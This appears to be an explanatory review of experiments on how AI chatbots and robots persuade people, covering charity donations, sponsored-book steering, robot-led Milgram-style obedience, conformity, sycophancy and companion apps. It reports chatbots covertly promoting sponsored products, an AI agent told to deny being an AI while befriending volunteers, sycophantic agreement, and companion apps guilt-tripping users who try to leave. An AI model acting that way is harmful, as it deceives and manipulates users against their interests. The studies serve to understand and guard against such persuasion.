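The petition experiments had no human asker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes human askers in the last of its four studies, which measured donations after three studies of attitudes. The researchers paid £140 an hour to 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Members of the public exchanged typed messages with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group had a non-political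 conversation.

| Conversation partner | People | Extra share of the £1 donated, compared with control | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The model raised about 21p more per person than the control conversation, and the canvassers raised about 7p more. The model's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio of the two effects, more than three to one, is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Most of the model's advantage came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the model.

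The canvassers had to work in writing and could not paste in prepared text, so they may have been worse at this task than at their usual one. The study also had no condition in which the chatbot or the canvassers simply made a plain request, so it does not show whether any particular technique works as well for a chatbot as for a person.

The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, and its instructions didn't mention leading people through increasingly large promises. People still rated it 12.6 points higher than the canvassers, on a 100-point scale, on questions about commitment escalation. That lead was larger than on the strategy it was instructed to use (10.3 points) and smaller only than its lead on questions about if-then plans (15.0 points).

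Claude may have asked for small commitments without being told to. But people also rated it higher on all 14 questions, which covered seven strategies, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Someone who has just decided to give 60p may agree with almost any favourable description of the conversation. Counting the promises in the transcripts would be a better measure, and randomly varying whether Claude asks for them would be better still.

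### Consistency appeals without an instruction to persuade

Language models appeal to consistency even when nobody has told them to persuade. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The main study compared how warmly the models treated each change of faith, but the researchers also examined 28 of the answers for Cialdini's principles. They found commitment and consistency in 23, more than any other principle.

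Most of these appeals presented the new faith as a continuation of what the user already valued. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í would be "not a rejection of your past". Other answers suggested small steps, such as reading scripture, attending a service or talking to a religious leader. Israelsen and colleagues point out that such steps may gradually increase a person's investment in the new faith, as the foot-in-the-door technique does.

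The figure of 23 out of 28 is rough. One of the researchers did the coding alone, and described the evidence as light to moderate. The sample contained equal numbers of answers at each level of encouragement, so it overrepresents the extremes. The category is also very broad, covering both a warning to a Jewish user that becoming a Jehovah's Witness would mean an enormous change of identity and reassurance that a change would fit. Advice to attend a service before converting is also what a sensible friend might give. No real users took part, so we don't know whether this advice moves people towards conversion or helps some of them discover that they don't want to convert.

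### Promises in charity conversations

Researchers can also look for an effect of consistency appeals in conversations between people, though this is less reliable. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, reanalysed 1,017 online chats in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. Three language models labelled each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages with one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation. Of the chats, 53.6% ended in a donation.

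When the persuader appealed to commitment and consistency, 63.5% of people donated, compared with 51.2% when the persuader did not. But nobody assigned the strategies at random, and a persuader is more likely to say "you told me you care about children" to somebody who has just said so. Once the analysis took account of how positive and interested the other person sounded, the wider family of commitment appeals no longer predicted donations. The data cannot show whether willing people prompted the appeals or the appeals made people more willing and so led to donations.

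Guilt shows how such comparisons can mislead. Only 32.7% of people donated in chats where the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, compared with 56.0% in the other chats. The rate was 45.9% when guilt first appeared early in the chat and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also have turned to it after everything else had failed, when the person was already likely to refuse. Reciprocity is linked to higher donations, but persuaders may have used it after people had already agreed to donate. In Petrova and colleagues' example, the persuader exclaims "That's great!", apparently because the other person has already agreed, and then offers to match the donation.

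Together, the types of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated. This fits the narrow range of results in the petition experiment. However, labelling errors would also weaken any relationship, and the three models chose the same label for only about a third of the messages.

### Steering a choice without a promise

A model can also change what people do without asking them for a promise. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models.

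| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Unlike the petition experiments, this experiment compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one. Both used the same interface and put the sponsored books in the same place, so the 34-point gap between them comes from what the model said about the books. Replacing the search page with a conversation made no significant difference by itself.

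It is again less clear which of the models' methods mattered. Readers chose a sponsored book most often when the model had raised doubts about the other books, described them flatly or tailored its praise to the reader. The models praised the sponsored books extravagantly in almost every conversation, so the analysis could not show whether this helped. The models also chose their methods in response to each reader, so, as in the charity chats, the methods may not have caused the outcome. Still, a reader who hears little about the alternatives has less reason to choose one, whether or not they have committed to anything.

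Few people noticed the steering. Among those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias, compared with 14.6% when the model had instructions to hide its aim. The warning and labels reduced choices of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the interval around that difference runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly left most of the effect in place.

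After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuaded readers valued their books as much as everyone else did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, including the one that had seen the labels all along. Most people who had kept their book therefore kept it again, just as people often stick to their choice after a low-ball.

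But in every group, most people gave up a book worth $7.40 on average for $1. They can't have cared much which book they picked, and a weak preference is easy to redirect. Readers who had to spend their own money might have compared the alternatives more carefully.

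## Authority and the example of others

People respond to who is asking, which Cialdini calls authority, and to what everyone else seems to be doing, which he calls social proof. Researchers can compare machines and humans fairly directly on authority, because they can replace the person giving orders with a robot and keep the rest of the experiment much the same.

### Milgram's shock experiments

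In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram invited volunteers to Yale University for what he said was a study of learning. The volunteer played the "teacher" and sat at a machine with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The "learner", an actor posing as another volunteer, was strapped to a chair in the next room. Each time the learner answered incorrectly, an experimenter in a grey lab coat told the teacher to press the next switch (Uzelac and Yang, *Obedience to Authority*).

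The shocks were fake, but the learner acted as if they hurt. He demanded to be let out at 150 volts, refused to answer at 300 and fell silent after 315. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

*New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) reports that in one version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 people (65%, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 78%) went on to 450 volts. Milgram ran many other versions, and full obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5%, depending on how close the teacher was to the learner, whether the experimenter was present and what kind of institution seemed to be in charge. A 2014 meta-analysis by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry put the average at about 43%. The famous two-thirds figure therefore comes from one arrangement, and if a machine replaced the experimenter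 in another, far more or far fewer people might obey.

Critics have asked whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Anyone who suspected a trick could press every switch without thinking they were hurting someone, so disbelief would make people look more obedient than they were. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, which suggests that many believed the shocks were real. But people also become distressed when they give shocks to a virtual learner, so distress doesn't prove that Milgram's participants were convinced.

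The experimenter also departed from his script, adding his own arguments when the four prods were not enough, according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which reports a new Polish experiment and reviews this debate. Some of the obedience may therefore be due to his persistence and ability to improvise. A language model would have the same advantage, unlike a robot limited to four recorded sentences.

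### Why people kept pressing

Milgram thought that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and no longer feel responsible. His own records fit this poorly. Many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer. When researchers later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. They may have judged differently while they were giving the shocks.

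Reicher, Haslam and colleagues argue that Milgram's participants continued out of "engaged followership", meaning that they identified with science and wanted the research to succeed. In a 2014 experiment, people kept working at an unpleasant task when prods appealed to scientific goals, but not when prods sounded like orders. Milgram's fourth prod, the only outright order, also tended to end in refusal. But participants may have objected to it because it contradicted a promise that they could leave whenever they liked.

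The Polish paper is sceptical of engaged followership. The 2014 experiment took place online and involved no harm to anyone. Experts who rated the versions of Milgram's experiment judged that participants in one version would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 62.5% of those participants obeyed fully. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) also examined whether obedience depends on a prestigious institution or a scientific purpose. People obeyed just as often when the session was presented as a commercial marketing test.

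People may also have kept going because stopping meant a confrontation. In versions of the experiment where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of 11% went to the end, compared with 55% in versions where they could not. Researchers sorted the versions into these two groups decades later, so other differences between the versions could explain part of the gap.

If people obey mainly because they fear a confrontation, they should find it much easier to defy a robot, since they have less reason to worry about seeming rude to it. If they obey because they believe in the research, a robot should do about as well as a professor, as long as they think it is working for science. The agentic state, in which people hand responsibility to an authority, is harder to apply because they might hand it to the robot itself or to whoever put the robot in charge.

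### Shorter versions and smaller steps

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. Jerry Burger's 2009 version stopped just after 150 volts, where the learner first demanded to be let out. Roughly three quarters of the people who passed that point in Milgram's comparable experiment continued to the end. Burger also screened out vulnerable people and told everyone several times that they could leave and keep their payment. Even so, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant.

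In Poland, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) asked 80 people to press up to ten switches, and 90% pressed them all, according to SPSP. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, but only eight people refused in total, so the difference was about six against two. In the 2025 experiment, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches in the usual procedure, compared with 31 of another 40 who had first spent eight minutes teaching the learner the answers. That difference could be due to chance, though the experimenter had to prod the second group more often.

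These replications are good evidence that people still obey, but they required less of participants than Milgram did. The 2025 version left out the learner's demand to be released, so nobody had to ignore it. The Polish researchers report that, when asked afterwards, none of the 80 participants in that experiment said they had doubted the shocks were real, though doubt would have been a convenient excuse for obeying.

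Gilbert (1981) proposed that people obeyed because each step was so small. The first switch delivers a very weak shock of 15 volts, and each later switch adds another 15. Someone who has just given 135 volts has no obvious reason to refuse at 150. Grzyb and Doliński call this a "multiple foot-in-the-door" in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*.

Doliński and Grzyb tested the proposal in 2016 by comparing a graded series of shocks with an order to give a severe shock straight away. If the small steps matter most, far fewer people should obey the sudden order. Grzyb and Doliński cite that test when they write that the explanation has not yet received empirical support, although they consider repeated small requests highly effective in other settings. Milgram's results are therefore poor evidence that gradual escalation makes people comply. In the petition experiment, too, a series of promises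 did little better than other strategies. But modern experiments are limited to 150 volts, so they can test only the first ten of Milgram's thirty steps, and the small steps may matter more later, when the learner is begging to be released.

### Robots that give the orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a professor order 20 people to press ten switches and a humanoid robot order another 20 to do the same. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two people who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

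With groups this small, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points either way, so the robot could have considerably less authority than the professor, or more. Obedience to the professor was also so high that obedience to the robot could hardly have exceeded it. The experiment shows that most people will obey a robot under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a person.

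Other researchers tested obedience with a tedious task instead of shocks. At the University of Manitoba, participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, after being told they could leave at any time. If they tried to stop, either an actor in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's. Two of the researchers report in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that 86% obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and some carried on even though they thought it might be broken. In a later study, *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues found that about half of participants continued for a robot, and that the type of body it had made no clear difference.

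Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the task in Poland with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot (*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*). They found that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. A 12-point gap is statistically significant only with more than 110 people in each group, so unless the experiment was large, the gap is weak evidence for the size of any disadvantage for robots.

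People also worked more slowly for Pepper. According to SWPS University, the researchers' employer, participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under a human. The average time per file was 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human, but those averages exaggerate the difference. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take about five hours, so a few people who almost stopped working probably raised the robot average.

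*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a study in which the experimenter left the room. Sixty people in the United States practised finding military vehicles in blurred radar images, coached by either a human or one of two robots. All the coaches, including the human, followed the same script and ignored any question it did not cover. The first four times a participant asked to move on to the real test, the coach urged them to keep practising. The researchers measured how long people continued after first asking to stop.

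| Task | Measure | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving shocks (Poland) | Pressed all ten switches | 90% | 90% |
| Renaming files (Canada) | Continued to the end | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files (Poland) | Obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Searching radar images (United States) | Extra time after asking to stop | 21.5 minutes | About 10 minutes |

The clearest of these differences is the gap of about 12 minutes in the radar task, which has a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18 minutes. People had worked equally hard for all the coaches before they asked to stop, so the robots didn't simply make the task less interesting. Another experiment, with 91 air force cadets, who are trained to follow orders, gave a similar result, even with a robot about six feet tall. The main weakness is that only one woman played the human coach in each experiment, so the gap partly reflects how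 persuasive those two women were.

The presence of people may help explain why robots did so well in the shock experiment and worse elsewhere. In an experiment with 40 people in each of four conditions, Dolinski found that participants obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. A robot may therefore have more authority when a researcher is nearby than when people are alone with it. The radar task fits this, since participants thought nobody was watching and some swore at the robot. But the tasks also differed in length and tedium, and no experiment has randomly varied whether a person stays in the room with the robot.

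All these robots also had the backing of a university, which had recruited and paid the participants and put the robot in charge. People who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the university. The marketing experiment suggests that an authority doesn't need the backing of science, but that authority was human, and participants still had an organisation to answer to. Researchers could test how much of the obedience is due to the robot itself by introducing the same robot as working for a university, a company or nobody in particular. A chatbot on somebody's phone usually has less institutional backing than these robots, and the user can close the window without facing anyone.

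People sometimes follow a robot even when they have good reason to doubt it. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, quotes researchers who had a robot guide volunteers out of a building during a simulated emergency. All the volunteers followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure to volunteers under time pressure. But people in an unfamiliar building may follow anyone who seems to know the way, and the presence of an emergency robot suggests that the building's owners trust it.

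### Peers instead of bosses

A robot may be more persuasive if it doesn't claim authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the robot Pepper try to change people's answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. People accepted its suggestions more often when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority, and more often when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not regard a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel that one that acts like an authority threatens their independence.

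The experiment had only 32 participants, and the two roles differed in more than authority. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, participants in the authority condition dealt only with Pepper, which played the researcher. In the peer condition, Saunderson played the researcher and Pepper helped. Pepper's suggestions may have seemed more credible there because a human had apparently chosen it as a helper. The rewards also always came before the penalties, so by then people had practised the tasks and may have needed the robot less.

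The result also doesn't contradict the obedience experiments, because Pepper offered an answer that might be right, whereas Milgram's experimenter told people to do something they already thought was wrong. A robot could be good at persuading people as a colleague and still get them to do more of a tedious task as a supervisor.

### Taking moral advice from an AI

People can also treat a machine as an authority when it gives no orders, by accepting its advice because of its source. Philosophers call this deference. It differs from being convinced by an argument, which people can check for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two in three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer offering $300.

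In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous choice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants believed that the author was a philosopher with a doctorate. Answers were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after the selfish advice than after the generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes earlier research in which people also trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave identical advice.

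The evidence that the AI and the philosopher were equally persuasive is weak. The confidence interval for the difference between their effects runs from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other, so either could have been much more persuasive than the other.

The second experiment, with 490 people, gives a more precise result. Participants first asked a chatbot for advice on problems they chose. Half got sensible answers, and the rest got nonsense, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. Both groups then received the same competent advice, in either a selfish or a generous version, about a dilemma they had already answered. The two versions moved people about 24 points apart after sensible answers and about 29 points apart after nonsense. The interval around that difference suggests that a bad record weakened the advice by 5 points at most.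 People gave little weight to what they had seen the machine do, as the volunteers in the emergency had.

In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice with no reasons moved people 7 points towards the selfish choice, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it. Adding good reasons did not make the advice significantly more persuasive than giving none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide case by case whether to defer to the AI, and do so as long as its advice seems good enough.

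That conclusion probably goes a little too far. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 7, so good reasons could have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so part of each shift may have come from thinking about the dilemma again. Still, a recommendation with no argument clearly did better than one with bad arguments, and Landes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues in which a short justification also failed to make advice more persuasive.

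### When everyone else gives the wrong answer

W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority* explains that Milgram's research grew out of work on conformity, which Solomon Asch had studied in the 1950s. In Asch's experiments, a participant sat with a group of confederates and said aloud which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but on most rounds all the confederates chose the same wrong line. Participants agreed with them on about a third of those rounds, though they almost never made such mistakes alone. Milgram wanted to know whether this kind of pressure could make people do something worse than misjudge a line.

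This result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. The rate fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers, which means many participants knew the right answer but were unwilling to say it. Psychologists call this normative influence, a wish to fit in or avoid disapproval. Informational influence occurs when people take what the majority says or does as evidence, as when someone follows a crowd out of a building without caring about its approval.

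Social proof can also work when the other people are absent. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) placed cards in hotel bathrooms asking guests to reuse their towels. About 35% did so when the card gave environmental reasons, and 44% when it said that most guests reused theirs. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) found no such advantage in German hotels, where most guests reused their towels anyway. But Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) combined the available experiments and concluded that they supported the effect overall. A gain of several percentage points is plausible where few people already do what the message asks, but it is much less certain than Asch's result.

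The example of others can also fail to change what people do. In one condition of Burger's obedience experiment, participants first saw someone else refuse to continue, yet they obeyed as often as participants who had not seen a refusal. One dissenter may have little influence while the experimenter is still in the room.

### Groups of robots and AI voices

Researchers have repeated Asch's conformity experiment with robots as the majority. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports that children deferred to robots' wrong answers about the lengths of lines, while adults did not. Other results are less clear. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which robots produced almost as much conformity as human confederates on a perceptual task.

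Venerina and colleagues asked 165 people in Russia to answer moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They divided the participants into four groups. The control group answered alone. The second group joined a video call with six confederates, who unanimously gave answers that most people in the control group had rejected. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. It gave the same kind of answers, adding a sentence or two of moral reasoning for one group but not the other. Everyone outside the control group said their answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form.

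| Source of the answers | Average distance from the reference answer (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The last column shows that more than half of what people said in front of the human group differed from what they wrote, which suggests that they were mostly avoiding disapproval. With the AI, they said what they wrote. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." If this holds generally, a chatbot has little normative influence and has to make its answer seem right to persuade people.

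The measure of conformity is harder to trust. Venerina and colleagues say they took the reference answers from the control group, but they also chose the scripted answers to contradict that group. If the reference answers did come from the control group, a smaller distance from them would mean less conformity. The interviews suggest that the researchers' interpretation is correct, because people who heard the AI give answers without reasons said they had ignored it.

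Even then, the data do not show that an AI with reasons matches a human majority. The interval around the difference between them runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, and 0.4 is about as large as the gap between the human group and the AI without reasons. The comparison is also between six people who gave no reasons and one AI that did. Six people with reasons might have had far more influence, and so might six AIs. Conformity to a group of AI agents remains largely untested in this experiment and others like it.

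Giving reasons made a clear difference in the Russian experiment but not in the study by Landes and colleagues, perhaps because the advice was different in kind. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a defensible choice, so people may accept that advice without an argument. The AI in the Russian experiment gave answers that most people found wrong, and participants who got no reasons called it a "soulless machine" or assumed that its training was incomplete. An explanation may matter most when the advice would otherwise look like a mistake. Testing this would require giving the same people acceptable and objectionable advice, with and without reasons.

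A chatbot can also use social proof without being part of the majority, for example by telling a user that most customers chose the longer contract. The majority is then human, as it was for the hotel guests, and the chatbot only reports its choice. A printed card could do that, so a chatbot probably can too, as long as users believe the claim. Users may take the majority's choice as a sign of what is sensible, even though they have little reason to fear disapproval from customers they will never meet.

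## Liking, urgency and emotional pressure

Liking and scarcity are the remaining two of Cialdini's six original principles. A chatbot can try to get users to like it through compliments, agreement or days of friendly conversation. It can also pressure them, for example by inventing a deadline or pleading with them not to leave.

### Liking and scarcity between people

Small similarities can raise compliance. In a 2004 experiment by Jerry Burger and colleagues, 62% of women students agreed to comment on another student's essay when they believed they shared that student's birthday, compared with 34% in the control group. The experiment was small, so the true effect may be much smaller. Regan's soft-drink experiment suggested that being pleasant may not be enough by itself to raise compliance.

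Flattery can work even when the person receiving it knows that it is insincere. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a paper on over-agreeable AI, cites an experiment from Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet in which a shop praised their sense of style. They discounted the praise when they thought about it, but their automatic reaction to the shop still became more favourable. The same leaflet went to everyone, so the praise couldn't have been based on how any of them dressed. This suggests that flattery from a chatbot could work too, although a more favourable reaction to a shop doesn't show that people would agree to a request.

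There is more evidence on scarcity, and it is more mixed. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) pooled 416 effects on purchase intentions from 131 studies. High demand worked best for practical products, limited supply for experiences, and deadlines for purchases that matter a lot to the buyer. A 2023 meta-analysis by Junior Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, however, found that limited quantities and limited time did not make people more likely to buy. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* likewise found that online offers with a deadline did not consistently outperform identical offers without one. Deadlines were more likely to help when they had an outside reason, such as a change of season.

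Online shops already show deadlines and stock levels automatically, so a chatbot should be able to use them too if users believe it, as with social proof.

### Seven days of friendship, then a request

In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters befriend someone by text message for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. All 34 interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money.

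Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could do the befriending. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added typing errors and delays to its messages and was told to deny being an AI. Participants agreed to talk with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

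Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. The AI persuaded 46% of them (10 people) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (4 people). Participants reported trusting the AI significantly more than the human and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The evidence for the trust result is stronger than the evidence for the compliance result, because Gressel and colleagues give no statistical test for the gap in installations. The same people received both requests, so the gap between the 10 who installed the AI's app and the 4 who installed the human's is statistically significant only if all four also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for the productivity tool.

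The experiment can't show that a week of friendship made people more compliant, because nobody received the request on the first day. It also can't show that the AI would have been the better friend under equal conditions, because the human partners chatted as part of their normal work duties, while the AI could answer throughout the day and restarted the conversation when it went quiet. A real scammer would benefit from that availability too, but it doesn't mean that each of the AI's messages was more persuasive.

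Some participants suspected the AI and asked it directly, but nearly all accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed real differences between the partners, even if they explained them away at the time. None of them knowingly befriended an AI, so the result applies only to an AI that passes as a person.

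### Chatbots that flatter and agree

Fogg and Nass, who ran the experiment on returning a computer's favours, also tested flattery in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Forty-one people played a guessing game with a computer that gave them praise or neutral feedback. Those it praised felt better and thought more highly of the computer, even when they knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. The sample was small, and the experiment measured opinions of the computer rather than compliance.

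Language models can flatter users more subtly by taking their side. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

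People whose chatbot took their side trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. On seven-point scales, they also felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

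This comparison does not show whether agreement increases trust or disagreement reduces it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to separate the two because it also included an ordinary chatbot. People trusted a chatbot with an "objective" manner about half a point less than the ordinary one, but they did not trust two sycophantic chatbots significantly more. Disagreement therefore seems to reduce trust more than extra flattery increases it. But if ordinary models already agree with users as readily as Cheng and colleagues found, there may have been little trust left to gain.

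Obvious flattery may backfire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. Those who found it more excited trusted it more, with correlations of about 0.25. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are correlations, so it is also possible that people who already distrust a chatbot are quicker to see it as obsequious.

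Over time, a chatbot's agreement may also make people turn to it more often. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks or had no AI to talk to. Compared with a neutral AI, a sycophantic one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. The effect was small (0.37 points on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.19). The shift appeared early and was linked to people feeling that the AI understood them. It did not depend on them becoming more certain of their views.

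Warning people about sycophancy may not protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. Warnings about biased autocomplete failed in much the same way.

These experiments mostly measured trust, self-judgement and willingness to return. None randomly assigned whether people were flattered before a request, so they don't show whether a chatbot that compliments people gets more of them to donate, sign or buy.

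### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the chatbots do when a user says goodbye.

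The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. Across 1,000 conversations on five popular apps, 37.4% of the companions' replies contained what they judged to be emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would suffer if left alone.

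These figures come from very short chats between the apps and simulated users. They do not measure how often real users encounter such replies, partly because many people leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, though people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. When the participants said goodbye, they received one of six replies and could either leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same replies, except that the neutral reply was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

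| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
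| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat significantly longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but from a baseline of about a quarter of a message per person. The neutral reply also wished the user a peaceful day, which needs no answer, whereas someone told that the companion has one more thing to say will naturally ask what it is. An ordinary question, such as what the user was doing that evening, might have delayed people almost as much. Comparing the manipulative replies with such a question would show how much the emotional content added.

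Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Guilt did not explain the effect of any reply, including the pleading one. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, since some wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person assured the companion that it had been "more than enough". People may therefore show a chatbot some courtesy even while it is trying to stop them from leaving.

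In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This makes trust an unlikely explanation for the effect, although neither period is long enough to develop the attachment that some users form over months.

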